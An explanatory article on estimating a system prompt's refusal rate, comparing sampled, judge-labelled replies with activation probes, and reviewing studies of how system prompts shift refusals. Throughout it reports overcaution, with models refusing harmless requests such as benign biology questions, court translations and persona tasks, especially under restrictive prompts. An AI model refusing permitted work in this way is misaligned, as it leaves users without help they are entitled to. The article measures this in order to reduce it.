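# Predicting a System Prompt's Refusal Rate: Activation Readings Compared with Sampled Completions

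## What is being predicted, and the two ways to predict it

When a language model serves as a chat assistant, its refusal rate is the share of replies in which it declines the user's request. This rate depends on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message to configure the model for a particular use. A company that rewrites its system prompt, or an auditor who has to approve it, wants to know the new refusal rate before customers use the updated assistant.

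There are two ways to predict the refusal rate under a new system prompt. A sampled estimate comes from letting the model write replies under that prompt, labeling each as a refusal or not, and counting the refusals. An activation estimate comes from stopping the model just before it would start to answer and computing a prediction from its activations, the numbers inside it at that point. The activation estimate takes less computation per request because the model writes nothing, but it is also less direct.

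Suppose a chain of garden centres puts a model on its website. The system prompt tells the model to help customers choose and use the chain's products, and not to help anyone hurt people or animals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls such a business an operator and lets it adjust or restrict the model's default behaviour. It gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing the weather.

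The garden centre can make a mistake by answering or by refusing. If a customer asks which product would poison the neighbour's dog without a vet noticing, an answer does harm. Refusing to say whether slug pellets are dangerous to dogs, however, turns away a customer who is trying to protect one. Anthropic counts that kind of refusal as a real downside too, and writes that unhelpfulness "is never trivially 'safe'".

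A system prompt can change how a model responds to both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the bare model with the same model on claude.ai, where it runs under a long production system prompt. The share of harmful requests that got a harmless response rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and the share of harmless requests refused rose from 0% to 0.34%. The first share is not a refusal rate, since a reply that steers the user somewhere safe also counts as harmless. Both shares also rose for the three earlier models that Anthropic tested in both settings. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that changing only the system prompt could substantially raise or lower refusals of harmless requests, although even prompts that stressed safety did not raise them to 100%.

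### The chance of a refusal, and the rate

For a request x and a system prompt s, p(x,s) is the chance that a reply sampled from the model is a refusal. The model, the sampling settings and the judge (whatever labels a reply as a refusal or not) must stay fixed, or p changes meaning.

For many requests p is close to 0 or 1, but for others the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, five times each at every setting of the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of words. Responses were labeled as refusals, partial answers or full answers. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least two different labels. Some of that variation is measurement noise. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely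 next word and should give the same response each time, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts still changed label, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge that assigned the labels was inconsistent. But one request for a copyrighted passage received ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers in twenty tries across the temperatures, and the judge's inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain that much variation.

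The refusal rate of a system prompt is the average of these chances over a stated set of n requests:

R(s) = [p(x₁,s) + p(x₂,s) + … + p(xₙ,s)] / n

R(s) has no meaning without the set. Take four requests to the garden centre's assistant, with invented chances of refusal and invented shares of the site's traffic:

| Request | p(x,s) | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| What gets rid of slugs? | 0.00 | 70% |
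| How do I kill an old tree stump? | 0.05 | 20% |
| Are slug pellets dangerous to dogs? | 0.35 | 9.9% |
| Which product would poison a dog without a vet noticing? | 0.96 | 0.1% |

The refusal rate averages 34% over the four requests. It is 13% without the last request, and 4.6% when all four are weighted by how often customers send them. All three figures are correct for the same model and system prompt, but they use different sets or weightings of requests.

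A refusal rate can also describe either a particular list of questions or the larger population of questions the list is meant to represent. NIST, the US standards agency, makes this distinction for benchmark scores, which can measure how a model does on particular items or estimate how it would do on the larger population of items like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. A garden centre cares about next month's customers, and how well a list of 200 test questions represents them depends on how well the questions were chosen.

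A single average over a mixed set also combines correct refusals with mistaken ones, so an auditor will usually want two rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used both rates to study what a system prompt changes. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt and measured discriminability (how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones) and the criterion (how readily the model refuses). The system prompts mostly changed the criterion. Models refused in 20.8% of replies under prompts that told them to prioritize refusal, compared with 15.5% under the other families. Effects on discriminability were smaller and varied from model to model. A higher refusal rate under a new system prompt is therefore weak evidence that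 the model has become better at choosing what to refuse.

### From prompt to reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases in how a model responds to a prompt. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. In the second, called decode, it generates the rest one token at a time, passing each new token back through the model to get the next, until it produces a token that marks the end. The model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, but it must generate the reply's tokens in sequence (*Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*, 2026).

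The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding two contributions to the vector, one that draws on the tokens up to and including the current one and one that depends on the current vector alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so each position in the prompt has 29 activations, counting the starting vector.

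A token's activation can depend only on that token and the text before it. The system prompt comes first, so its activations are the same whatever the customer asks. The request follows, and then a few fixed tokens of the chat format, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model has processed the system prompt and the complete request together only at these last tokens. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses the activation at the final one for that reason, and because the model computes the probabilities of the reply's first word from that token's final-layer activation in one step. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing unnecessary refusals, reads activations at the same position.

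### Projections and probes

To use an activation, an auditor has to reduce its two thousand numbers to one. The simplest way is to project the activation onto a direction in activation space, here the refusal direction, along which the activations of refused and answered requests differ on average. The projection is the length of the activation's component along that direction, with a minus sign if the component points the opposite way.

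The projection measures only the part of an activation that lies along the refusal direction. In a two-dimensional example, suppose that direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Under the garden centre's old system prompt, the question about slug pellets and dogs gives the activation (4, −1), and its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.6. Under a stricter system prompt, the same question gives (1, 4), and the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8. Both activations have a length of about 4.1, but the second has a larger projection because it points much closer to the refusal direction.

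A projection of 3.8 is a score, and nobody can read a percentage from it. A probe goes one step further. It is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the activation. It then squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1:

estimated chance of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. With w = (0.9, 1.2) and b = −4.05, the formula gives 0.16 and 0.84 for the two activations above. If the probe is accurate, these numbers are close to p(x,s) under the two system prompts. Averaging the probe's outputs over the whole request set under one system prompt s gives an activation estimate of R(s). The formula returns a number between 0 and 1 for any activation, so an experiment is needed to tell whether its outputs are close to p(x,s) for a system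 prompt that was not used to fit the probe.

### What a reading before generation can predict

Given the same system prompt and request, a model computes the same activation vector at the last position of the prompt every time, because chance enters only when the model begins to sample tokens. The sampled replies can still differ. If 35 of 100 replies are refusals, the same vector preceded all 100, so a probe reading that vector can at most predict the refusal rate of 0.35, not which replies will be refusals.

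An activation reading can vary slightly between runs because computers round differently when the batch size or numerical precision changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested three models and found that these rounding differences flipped fewer than one in a thousand probe classifications when the activations were taken at the prompt. The same differences do change which tokens the model generates.

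Accuracy on single replies can make a probe look worse than it is at estimating rates. Suppose a perfect probe returns the exact refusal rates for the garden centre's four requests: 0.00, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.96. The best way to predict single replies from these rates is to predict "no refusal" for the first three requests and "refusal" for the last. Those predictions will be right with probabilities of 1.00, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.96, or 89% of the time on average. The other 11% are errors due to random sampling, even though the probe's estimate of R(s) is exact. Larsen's data suggest that real ceilings can be about this low, since a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 matched the label that many replies supported only 90.3% of the time.

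*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes the two targets in a related problem, predicting whether a model will solve a task. Some of its probes predict the expected success rate over many attempts, and others predict whether a single attempt will succeed.

The perfect probe is an upper limit, and real probes fall systematically short of it. The prompt's activations together determine p(x,s), because the model's output depends only on them and on random sampling. But a single vector from one layer may carry only part of that information, and a linear probe picks up only the part that lies along one direction. p(x,s) is probably harder to predict from activations when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because it then averages over every course the reasoning might take. Still, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that the last token of the input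 often holds enough information to predict how the output will behave.

### Ranking, stating and certifying

How good an estimate has to be depends on what someone means to do with it.

The garden centre may have three drafts of a system prompt and want the one that refuses the fewest harmless questions, in which case it only needs to rank them. Suppose the true rates are 4%, 9% and 15%, and the activation estimates are 12%, 17% and 23%. Every estimate is eight points too high, but the ranking is correct. Ranking can fail when the error differs between two system prompts by more than the gap between their true rates. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, some prompts were easy to rank. All 13 models were more ready to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, though three of the models saw only about 30 requests each. Other prompts were much closer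 together: vague instructions produced refusals in 14.5% of replies, explicit ones in 16.5%, and explicit ones with a fallback rule for doubtful cases in 17.4%. To rank the last two reliably, a score must have nearly the same error on both.

Stating a rate is harder than ranking drafts, because the level also has to be right. The estimates that ranked the three drafts perfectly would be useless as refusal rates. To state a rate, the probe has to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 20% of the requests to which it assigns a 20% chance of refusal are refused. The tolerable error depends on the rate. An error of eight points might be acceptable for a system prompt that refuses half of all requests, but an error of even one point is nearly three times the difference between 0% and 0.34% that Anthropic reported for harmless requests.

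Certifying that a rate lies below a limit requires an upper bound that holds with a known degree of confidence, not just a good estimate. Sampled replies can supply this bound through the rule of three, which says that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Kazei applies the rule to a check on a judge, where a second grader agreed with the judge on all 30 labels, which bounds their disagreement at 10%. If the garden centre has promised that its assistant will refuse no more than 1% of harmless questions, it can certify this by sampling one reply to each of about 300 harmless questions, picked at random from those that customers send, provided none of the replies is a refusal.

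An activation estimate of 0.4% for the same questions has no such bound. Readings from thousands more requests would reduce the error due to which questions happened to be in the set. They would not correct the error if the probe systematically underestimates the refusal rate under the new system prompt, and only sampled replies can show whether it does.

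## Measuring the refusal rate by sampling replies

To estimate a refusal rate by sampling, an auditor chooses the requests, fixes the temperature and maximum reply length, collects one or more replies to each request, labels them, averages the labels, and puts an interval around the average. The choices at each step can change the result by several percentage points even when the system prompt stays the same.

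### Requests and settings

The requests should match those the deployed assistant will receive, including their language. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built a benchmark for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models to translate and summarize rulings about violent and sexual crimes. Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of the translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German, although both sets came from the same 100 passages. The researchers picked passages for the severity of their content. Picking passages that a particular model had refused would have made the benchmark depend on that model.

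Replies should be sampled at the temperature the deployed assistant uses. Evaluators often set it to 0 to remove randomness, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that this can bias the average. At temperature 0, the model tends never to refuse a request that it would otherwise refuse 35% of the time. The garden centre's three harmless requests could then show a refusal rate of 0% when the real average is 13%.

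Limiting reply length saves tokens but can change labels. Some replies open with an apology and then supply what the user asked for. If the limit falls between the two, the judge receives only the apology. Larsen capped replies at 512 tokens. Gupta and Tanwisuth used the same cap for their open models but raised it to 4,096 for three commercial models.

On commercial services, a content filter may block a request before the model's reply reaches the user. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) counted these blocks as refusals in *RefusalBench*, a benchmark of biological research requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded empty replies that a provider had blocked. Customers will hardly notice the difference between a block and a refusal, but an auditor comparing estimates from sampled replies with estimates from activations should, because a model's activations carry no information about a filter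 outside the model.

### How many requests, and how many replies to each

Suppose an auditor draws n requests at random from the population of interest and collects k replies to each. For each request, let y be the share of the k replies that are refusals. The sampled estimate is the average of the n values of y.

Two things make y vary. Requests differ in their chance of refusal p, and this contributes a variance of Var(p). For a given request, each reply is a refusal with probability p, which gives a single reply a variance of p(1−p) and the average of k independent replies a variance of p(1−p)/k. The law of total variance says to average this second variance over the requests and add it to the first. Averaging over n independent requests then divides the sum by n:

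variance of the estimate = [Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]/k] / n

Here E means the average over requests. Miller gives the same formula for evaluation scores in general.

Take a system prompt with a mean refusal rate of 0.30 and Var(p) = 0.15. The average of p² is the variance plus the squared mean, 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24, so E[p(1−p)] = 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, then depends on n and k as follows:

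| Requests (n) | Replies to each (k) | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

Sampling five replies to each of the 200 requests instead of one requires five times as much sampling and barely reduces the error. Even with unlimited replies per request, an error of 2.7 points would remain, because the estimate would still depend on which 200 requests were sampled. A perfect probe that reads only those 200 requests would have the same error.

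In the invented example above, sampling accounts for 0.06 of the total variance of 0.21, or 29%. This is close to the share in a real study. Wuhrmann and colleagues ran each of their prompts three times and attributed 27% of the variation in outcomes to sampling and the rest to stable differences between prompts. Repeats would help more if most requests were borderline. In Miller's illustration, where the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeats can remove up to two-thirds of the variance.

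For a fixed total of nk replies, new requests give a more precise estimate of the population rate than repeats do, because the second part of the formula depends only on the total, while the first part shrinks as n grows. Repeats are useful when good new requests are hard to find, or when the auditor wants p for a particular request, which a single reply can only estimate as 0 or 1. They also make sense if the 200 requests are the target, such as a contractual list of questions that the assistant must answer. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that only the randomness of the replies matters in that case. Var(p) drops out, and five replies to each request instead of one cut the error from 1.7 points to 0.8.

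The formula assumes that the requests are independent, but paraphrases or translations of one request are not. Wuhrmann and colleagues made 5,200 prompts out of 100 passages, so their benchmark provides much less evidence about new passages than 5,200 independent requests would. Miller recommends grouping related questions when computing the standard error, and found that this roughly tripled it on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

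The usual 95% interval for a refusal rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For an estimate of 30% from 1,000 requests, that is 30% ± 2.8 points. This interval works poorly in small samples and near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses none of 180 requests, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. One alternative, the Wilson interval, gives 0% to 2.1% for the same 180 requests.

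### Comparing two system prompts

An auditor who wants to know whether a new system prompt raises the refusal rate should test the old and new prompts on the same requests. If each prompt gets its own random sample, one sample may contain more borderline requests by chance, and the difference looks like an effect of the prompt. Using the same requests for both mostly removes this source of error.

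Suppose both system prompts have the variances from the example above, and the requests' chances of refusal under the two prompts have a correlation of 0.9. Testing each prompt on a separate sample of 200 requests, with one reply to each, gives the difference between the two estimated rates a standard error of √2 × 3.24, or 4.6 points. Testing both prompts on the same 200 requests reduces the variance due to the choice of requests from 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 to 0.30 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.03. The variance due to sampling replies stays at 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, so the standard error is √(0.15/200), or 2.7 points.

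Repeated replies help much more when the requests are shared, because most of the variance then comes from sampling replies. Five replies per request reduce the error to 1.6 points with shared requests, but only to 4.0 with separate samples. A five-point effect would be easy to see with shared requests but hard to tell from noise with separate samples. A thousand shared requests with one reply each would reduce the error further, to 1.2 points. Wang found the same pattern in comparisons between models. When both models answered the same questions, sampling answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions.

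Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) used this design with one reply per request in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They sent 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics to four small models, with and without an opening line in which the user claims a legal role, such as defense lawyer. They compared the results using McNemar's test, which ignores requests that got the same label both times and compares how many switched from answered to refused with how many switched the other way. Refusals rose significantly in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3 8B, refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without the opening line and showed no significant change with it.

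### When the judge is wrong

So far every label has been correct. Real judges miss some refusals and mistake some answers for refusals. A judge's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it labels as something else. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for what the judge will report when the true rate is R:

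reported rate = sensitivity × R + (1 − specificity) × (1 − R)

A judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity would measure a true refusal rate of 30% as 28.5% + 2.1% = 30.6%, because the missed refusals and the false alarms nearly cancel. It would measure a true rate of 2% as 1.9% + 2.9% = 4.8%. When only 2% of replies are refusals, false alarms from the other 98% would make up about six in ten of the refusals it counts.

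Solving the formula for R gives a correction:

R = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a set of hand-labelled replies. It works well for mid-range rates, but at low rates a small error in the specificity estimate changes the result substantially. If the judge flags 4.8% of replies as refusals and the auditor estimates its specificity at 97%, the corrected rate is 2.0%. It would be 0.9% with a specificity of 96% and 3.1% with 98%. Even with three hundred hand-labelled replies, the specificity estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so all three corrected rates are plausible. When refusals are rare, it may be easier for a person to read every reply the judge flagged, plus a sample of the rest.

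Judges vary a great deal in quality. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared automatic judges with human consensus on 200 replies from 32 models. Matching set phrases such as "I cannot" found only 53 of the 94 refusals (56%), because many models declined in indirect language. A model trained to recognize refusals found 87, but it also mislabelled 13 of the 106 other replies, while the phrase match mislabelled 4. If those error rates held on harmless requests with a true refusal rate of 2%, the phrase match would give an estimate of 4.8%, and the trained judge, though more accurate overall on the 200 replies, would give 13.9%.

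The judge's errors matter less for a comparison if its error rates are the same under both system prompts. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity shrinks every difference by the same factor, 0.92, so the ranking doesn't change. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of hand labels across models assumes that the judge errs equally on all of them, and the same assumption can fail across system prompts. If a new prompt tells the garden centre's assistant to turn people down warmly, without apologizing, the judge's sensitivity might drop from 95% to 60%. A true refusal rate of 30% would then be measured as 20.1%, and the garden centre would think it had cut refusals by a third. The hand-labelled replies should therefore include some from every system prompt in the comparison.

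### Replies that neither answer nor refuse

Some disagreement between judges is about what counts as a refusal. Larsen had two language models label the same 35,005 replies to harmful requests as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 87.0% as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku 80.4%, largely because Haiku labelled as partial many replies that Llama labelled as refusals. Counting partial answers as refusals raises Haiku's figure to 91.7%.

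People find the partial cases hard too. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 97% agreement on refusals but only 49% on partial refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the WildGuard classifier agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, and the human annotators disagreed mostly on cases of partial compliance.

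How clarifying questions are counted can change the rate even more. If a customer asks what will kill the thing in the shed, the model can reasonably ask what the thing is. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, about a third of replies asked for clarification, roughly twice as many as refused. They counted the two separately; counting both as refusals would have tripled the rate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) set rules for such cases before labelling in bulk. A reply that only asks for missing information in a harmless request counts as ambiguous. A reply that hedges and never gets to any substance counts as a refusal, as does an on-topic reply to a harmful request that leaves out everything usable.

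That last rule is debatable, because a safe alternative may be exactly what an operator wants. A reply that won't discuss doses of slug pellets but gives the number of a poison helpline refuses part of the request but still helps. Automatic judges are bad at recognizing such replies. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person label 105 replies without seeing the automatic labels. Their judge agreed on 18 of the 21 replies the person labelled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. It classified most of the other 22 as compliance and six as refusals.

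Auditors should ideally record several categories of reply and report how the refusal rate depends on which ones count as refusals. Weidener and colleagues use five categories, from full compliance to no usable response. Across their 19 models, direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of replies, and adding unusable responses and partial compliance raised this to 47.3%. Some unwanted behaviour never appears in a refusal rate. In the Swiss court benchmark, Gemma 4 31B refused at most 0.2% of requests but attached content warnings to 26.5% of its translations. The auditor has to use the same definition of refusal for both methods, because a probe trained on one definition will look inaccurate against samples labelled by another.

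### What sampling has shown about system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the largest of these experiments, with about 2.4 million replies. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each giving the model a different priority: to answer, refuse, clarify, rely on evidence, respect the order of instructions, distrust quoted text, offer safe help, or analyze harmful text without acting on it. Each family had three levels of clarity and three wordings at each level, for a total of 72 prompts. They tested 13 models with these prompts and with no system prompt, and ran the open models at temperature 0.

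To separate discriminability from the criterion, they used the share H of unsafe requests refused and the share F of safe requests refused. The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A lower criterion means that the model refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe. The criterion averaged 0.302 under the Refuse prompts and 0.553 under the Answer prompts. For a model with a discriminability of 2.37, about the average in the experiment, lowering the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

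Prompt family accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the criterion and 8.0% of the variation in discriminability. Clarity accounted for 18.8% of the variation in the criterion and had no significant effect on discriminability. Differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each measure. Each percentage is a share of the variation left after removing what the other factors explain.

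The evidence for the ten open models is solid, since each answered 850 requests under every prompt. It is weak for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each received only about 30. The 28 requests that all 13 models shared included just eight unsafe ones, so a changed result on one of those eight moves H by 12.5 points under a single prompt. The main pattern still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth dropped the three models or restricted every model to the shared 28 requests. Each of their prompts also sets only one priority, whereas a real system prompt mixes several with product details and rules about tone.

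Weidener and colleagues tested fewer system prompts and found much bigger effects. They took 36 of their biology requests, a third of them benign, and sampled five replies to each from five models under four conditions: no system prompt, a prompt casting the model as a careful senior researcher, one vouching for the user as a credentialed scientist, and one telling the model to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates were:

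| Model | No system prompt | Senior researcher | Credentialed user | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

Amazon Nova Pro and Mistral Large 3 had indistinguishable refusal rates under three of the conditions, but differed by 51 percentage points under the fourth, which included the restrictive instruction. This gap could not have been predicted from the other three conditions.

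Weidener and colleagues describe the two Anthropic models as stable, with refusal rates that varied by at most 6.7 points. They suggest that a filter outside the model is the reason, since most of those refusals came back as blocked content. But both models refused every borderline and dual-use request under all four conditions, so the overall rates could vary only through the benign third. Sonnet's refusal rate on benign requests rose 20 points, from 41.7% with no system prompt to 61.7% when the prompt vouched for the user, although this is based on only 12 requests.

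The intervals in this experiment are also too narrow. Weidener and colleagues give Nova Pro's 86.7% a range of 81% to 91%, treating the 180 replies in each cell as independent, but those replies come from only 36 requests, with five replies to each. If all five replies to a request always agreed, the range would be about 72% to 94%. One of the three judges also malfunctioned and applied the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the replies it rated, including long technical answers. The researchers noticed and stopped counting that label as a refusal. Reading a few replies before relying on the totals can catch this kind of error. The jump from 0% to 87% holds despite both problems.

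Giving a model a persona has changed refusal rates less than telling it to refuse. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to do three harmless classification tasks from the point of view of 15 personas, such as a Muslim person or a physically disabled person. Each task had nine wordings, which made too many combinations to run, so they drew about ten at random for each text. Average refusal rates ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied persona to 14.7% for a Black one. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B never did.

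That study put its personas in the request rather than in a system prompt, and it identified refusals using a list of opening phrases that no human had checked. The list includes "no" followed by a comma, and some of the prompts ask whether a given person would classify a text in a certain way, so a plain negative answer could have counted as a refusal. The large differences between models probably hold despite these problems, but the smaller differences between personas are less certain.

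The direction of an effect can even change from one setting to another. Kucherenko and colleagues found that when users introduced themselves as counsel to a national supreme court, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals on English paragraphs from real Swiss judgments rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Wuhrmann and colleagues added a single sentence identifying the court to the system prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, and refusals fell by half. An auditor who had seen only one of these results would have wrongly predicted the direction of the other. The experiments differed in model size, the position of the sentence and the task. The second also ran each request only once per system prompt, on a subset chosen to include many requests that had caused trouble before.

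## Computing an estimate from activations

An activation estimate usually needs sampled replies too, but only while the auditor is fitting it to a model. After that, the auditor can score a new system prompt without generating any text. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of requests and several system prompts for fitting, and pair every request with every system prompt.
2. Sample replies to each pair and record the share that the judge labels as refusals.
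3. Run the model on each pair up to the end of the prompt, and save the activations at several layers and token positions.
4. Fit a direction or a probe at each layer and position, and keep the one that works best on pairs left out of the fit.
5. Put the new system prompt before each request in the target set, run the model up to the chosen position, and compute the score.
6. Average the scores over the requests.

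The first four steps happen once per model, and the last two happen for every new system prompt. Some researchers skip the second step and label requests as harmful or harmless instead, which takes less work but changes what the score measures.

### Fitting a direction or a probe

The simplest fit is the difference in means. The auditor averages the activations of the refused requests, averages those of the answered requests, and subtracts:

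r = (mean activation of refused requests) − (mean activation of answered requests)

Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction r̂, which has length 1. The projection of a new activation h is the dot product r̂·h.

Suppose two answered requests have the activations (1, 0) and (−3, 2), and two refused requests have (0, 6) and (4, 4). The means are (−1, 1) and (2, 5), so r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as in the earlier garden centre example. The answered requests have projections of 0.6 and −0.2, and the refused ones 4.8 and 5.6.

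A logistic probe finds its weights w and constant b by minimizing a loss, summed over all the fitting examples:

loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

Here q is the probe's output, and y is the share of sampled replies that were refusals. A request with 7 refusals in 20 replies has y = 0.35. This has the same effect on the fit as 20 examples with identical activations, 7 labeled as refusals and 13 as answers, each with weight 1/20. For any one activation, the loss is smallest when q equals y, so a probe fitted to these shares estimates the probability of refusal.

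The garden centre's earlier probe had w = (0.9, 1.2) and b = −4.05. These weights are 1.5 times r̂, so its output depends only on the projection and crosses 50% at a projection of 2.7. A real probe's weights rarely line up with the difference in means so neatly, because the regression also takes account of how the numbers in an activation vary together. With a stricter system prompt, the probe might give:

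| Request | Projection | Estimated chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What gets rid of slugs? | 0.2 | 2% |
| How do I kill an old tree stump? | 0.7 | 5% |
| Are slug pellets dangerous to dogs? | 3.8 | 84% |
| Which product would poison a dog without a vet noticing? | 5.2 | 98% |

The activation estimate of the refusal rate is the average of the last column, 47%. The projections have to be converted before they are averaged, because the logistic curve is not a straight line and averaging first would give 42%.

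Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a fitting set may have only a few hundred examples. An unrestricted regression can then fit almost any labels, including wrong ones, so researchers penalize large weights or first reduce the activation to a few numbers. The difference in means has nothing to tune, so it is safer for small fitting sets.

The estimate also depends on scale. *EmoRSS* standardizes each number in the activation before fitting, so that numbers with a large range don't dominate, and then converts the weights back. If number j has standard deviation σⱼ and fitted weight βⱼ, its weight on the original scale is βⱼ/σⱼ. *EmoRSS* then divides each projection by the standard deviation of projections on ordinary requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the cosine between the activation and the direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's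 length. Changes in that length alone don't affect the cosine, so it can rank two system prompts differently from the projection.

### An early version with three safety prompts

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, carried out most of this procedure on eight open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They were studying how refusals change under safety prompts, which are system prompts that tell a model to avoid harmful content.

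The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb. One pair was about how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The harmful and harmless questions averaged 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, so neither format nor length could distinguish them. The researchers gave each model every question without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, then sampled 20 replies to each of the 800 combinations.

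For each combination, they took the last layer's activation at the last input token. They reduced it to four numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Then they fitted a logistic regression to predict the share of refusals among the 20 replies from those four numbers.

The safety prompts changed behaviour by very different amounts from model to model. In this selection of four models, the ranges cover the three prompts:

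| Model | Harmful requests answered, without → with a safety prompt | Harmless requests refused, without → with a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 10–21% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% → 2–5% | 1% → 5–8% |
| Orca 2 | 54% → 2–3% | 0% → 4–9% |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65% → 20–55% | 0% → 0–5% |

Zheng and colleagues considered whether the safety prompts work by helping a model tell harmful questions from harmless ones or by making it more likely to refuse in general. The activations supported the second explanation. Harmful and harmless questions already lay in different regions without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably move them further apart. All three prompts shifted both groups in similar directions, usually partly along the refusal direction. The researchers judged the separation from plots and did not measure it, so they could have missed a small improvement.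 But Gupta and Tanwisuth later reached much the same conclusion from replies alone.

A second experiment tested whether the fitted direction was related to the models' behaviour. The researchers treated the safety prompt as a list of adjustable vectors and tuned it to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones the opposite way. On a separate benchmark, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 9.8% to 1.6%, averaged over the eight models. Refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. When the researchers dropped the refusal objective and kept the one for recognizing harmfulness, the models still answered 7.8% of the harmful requests.

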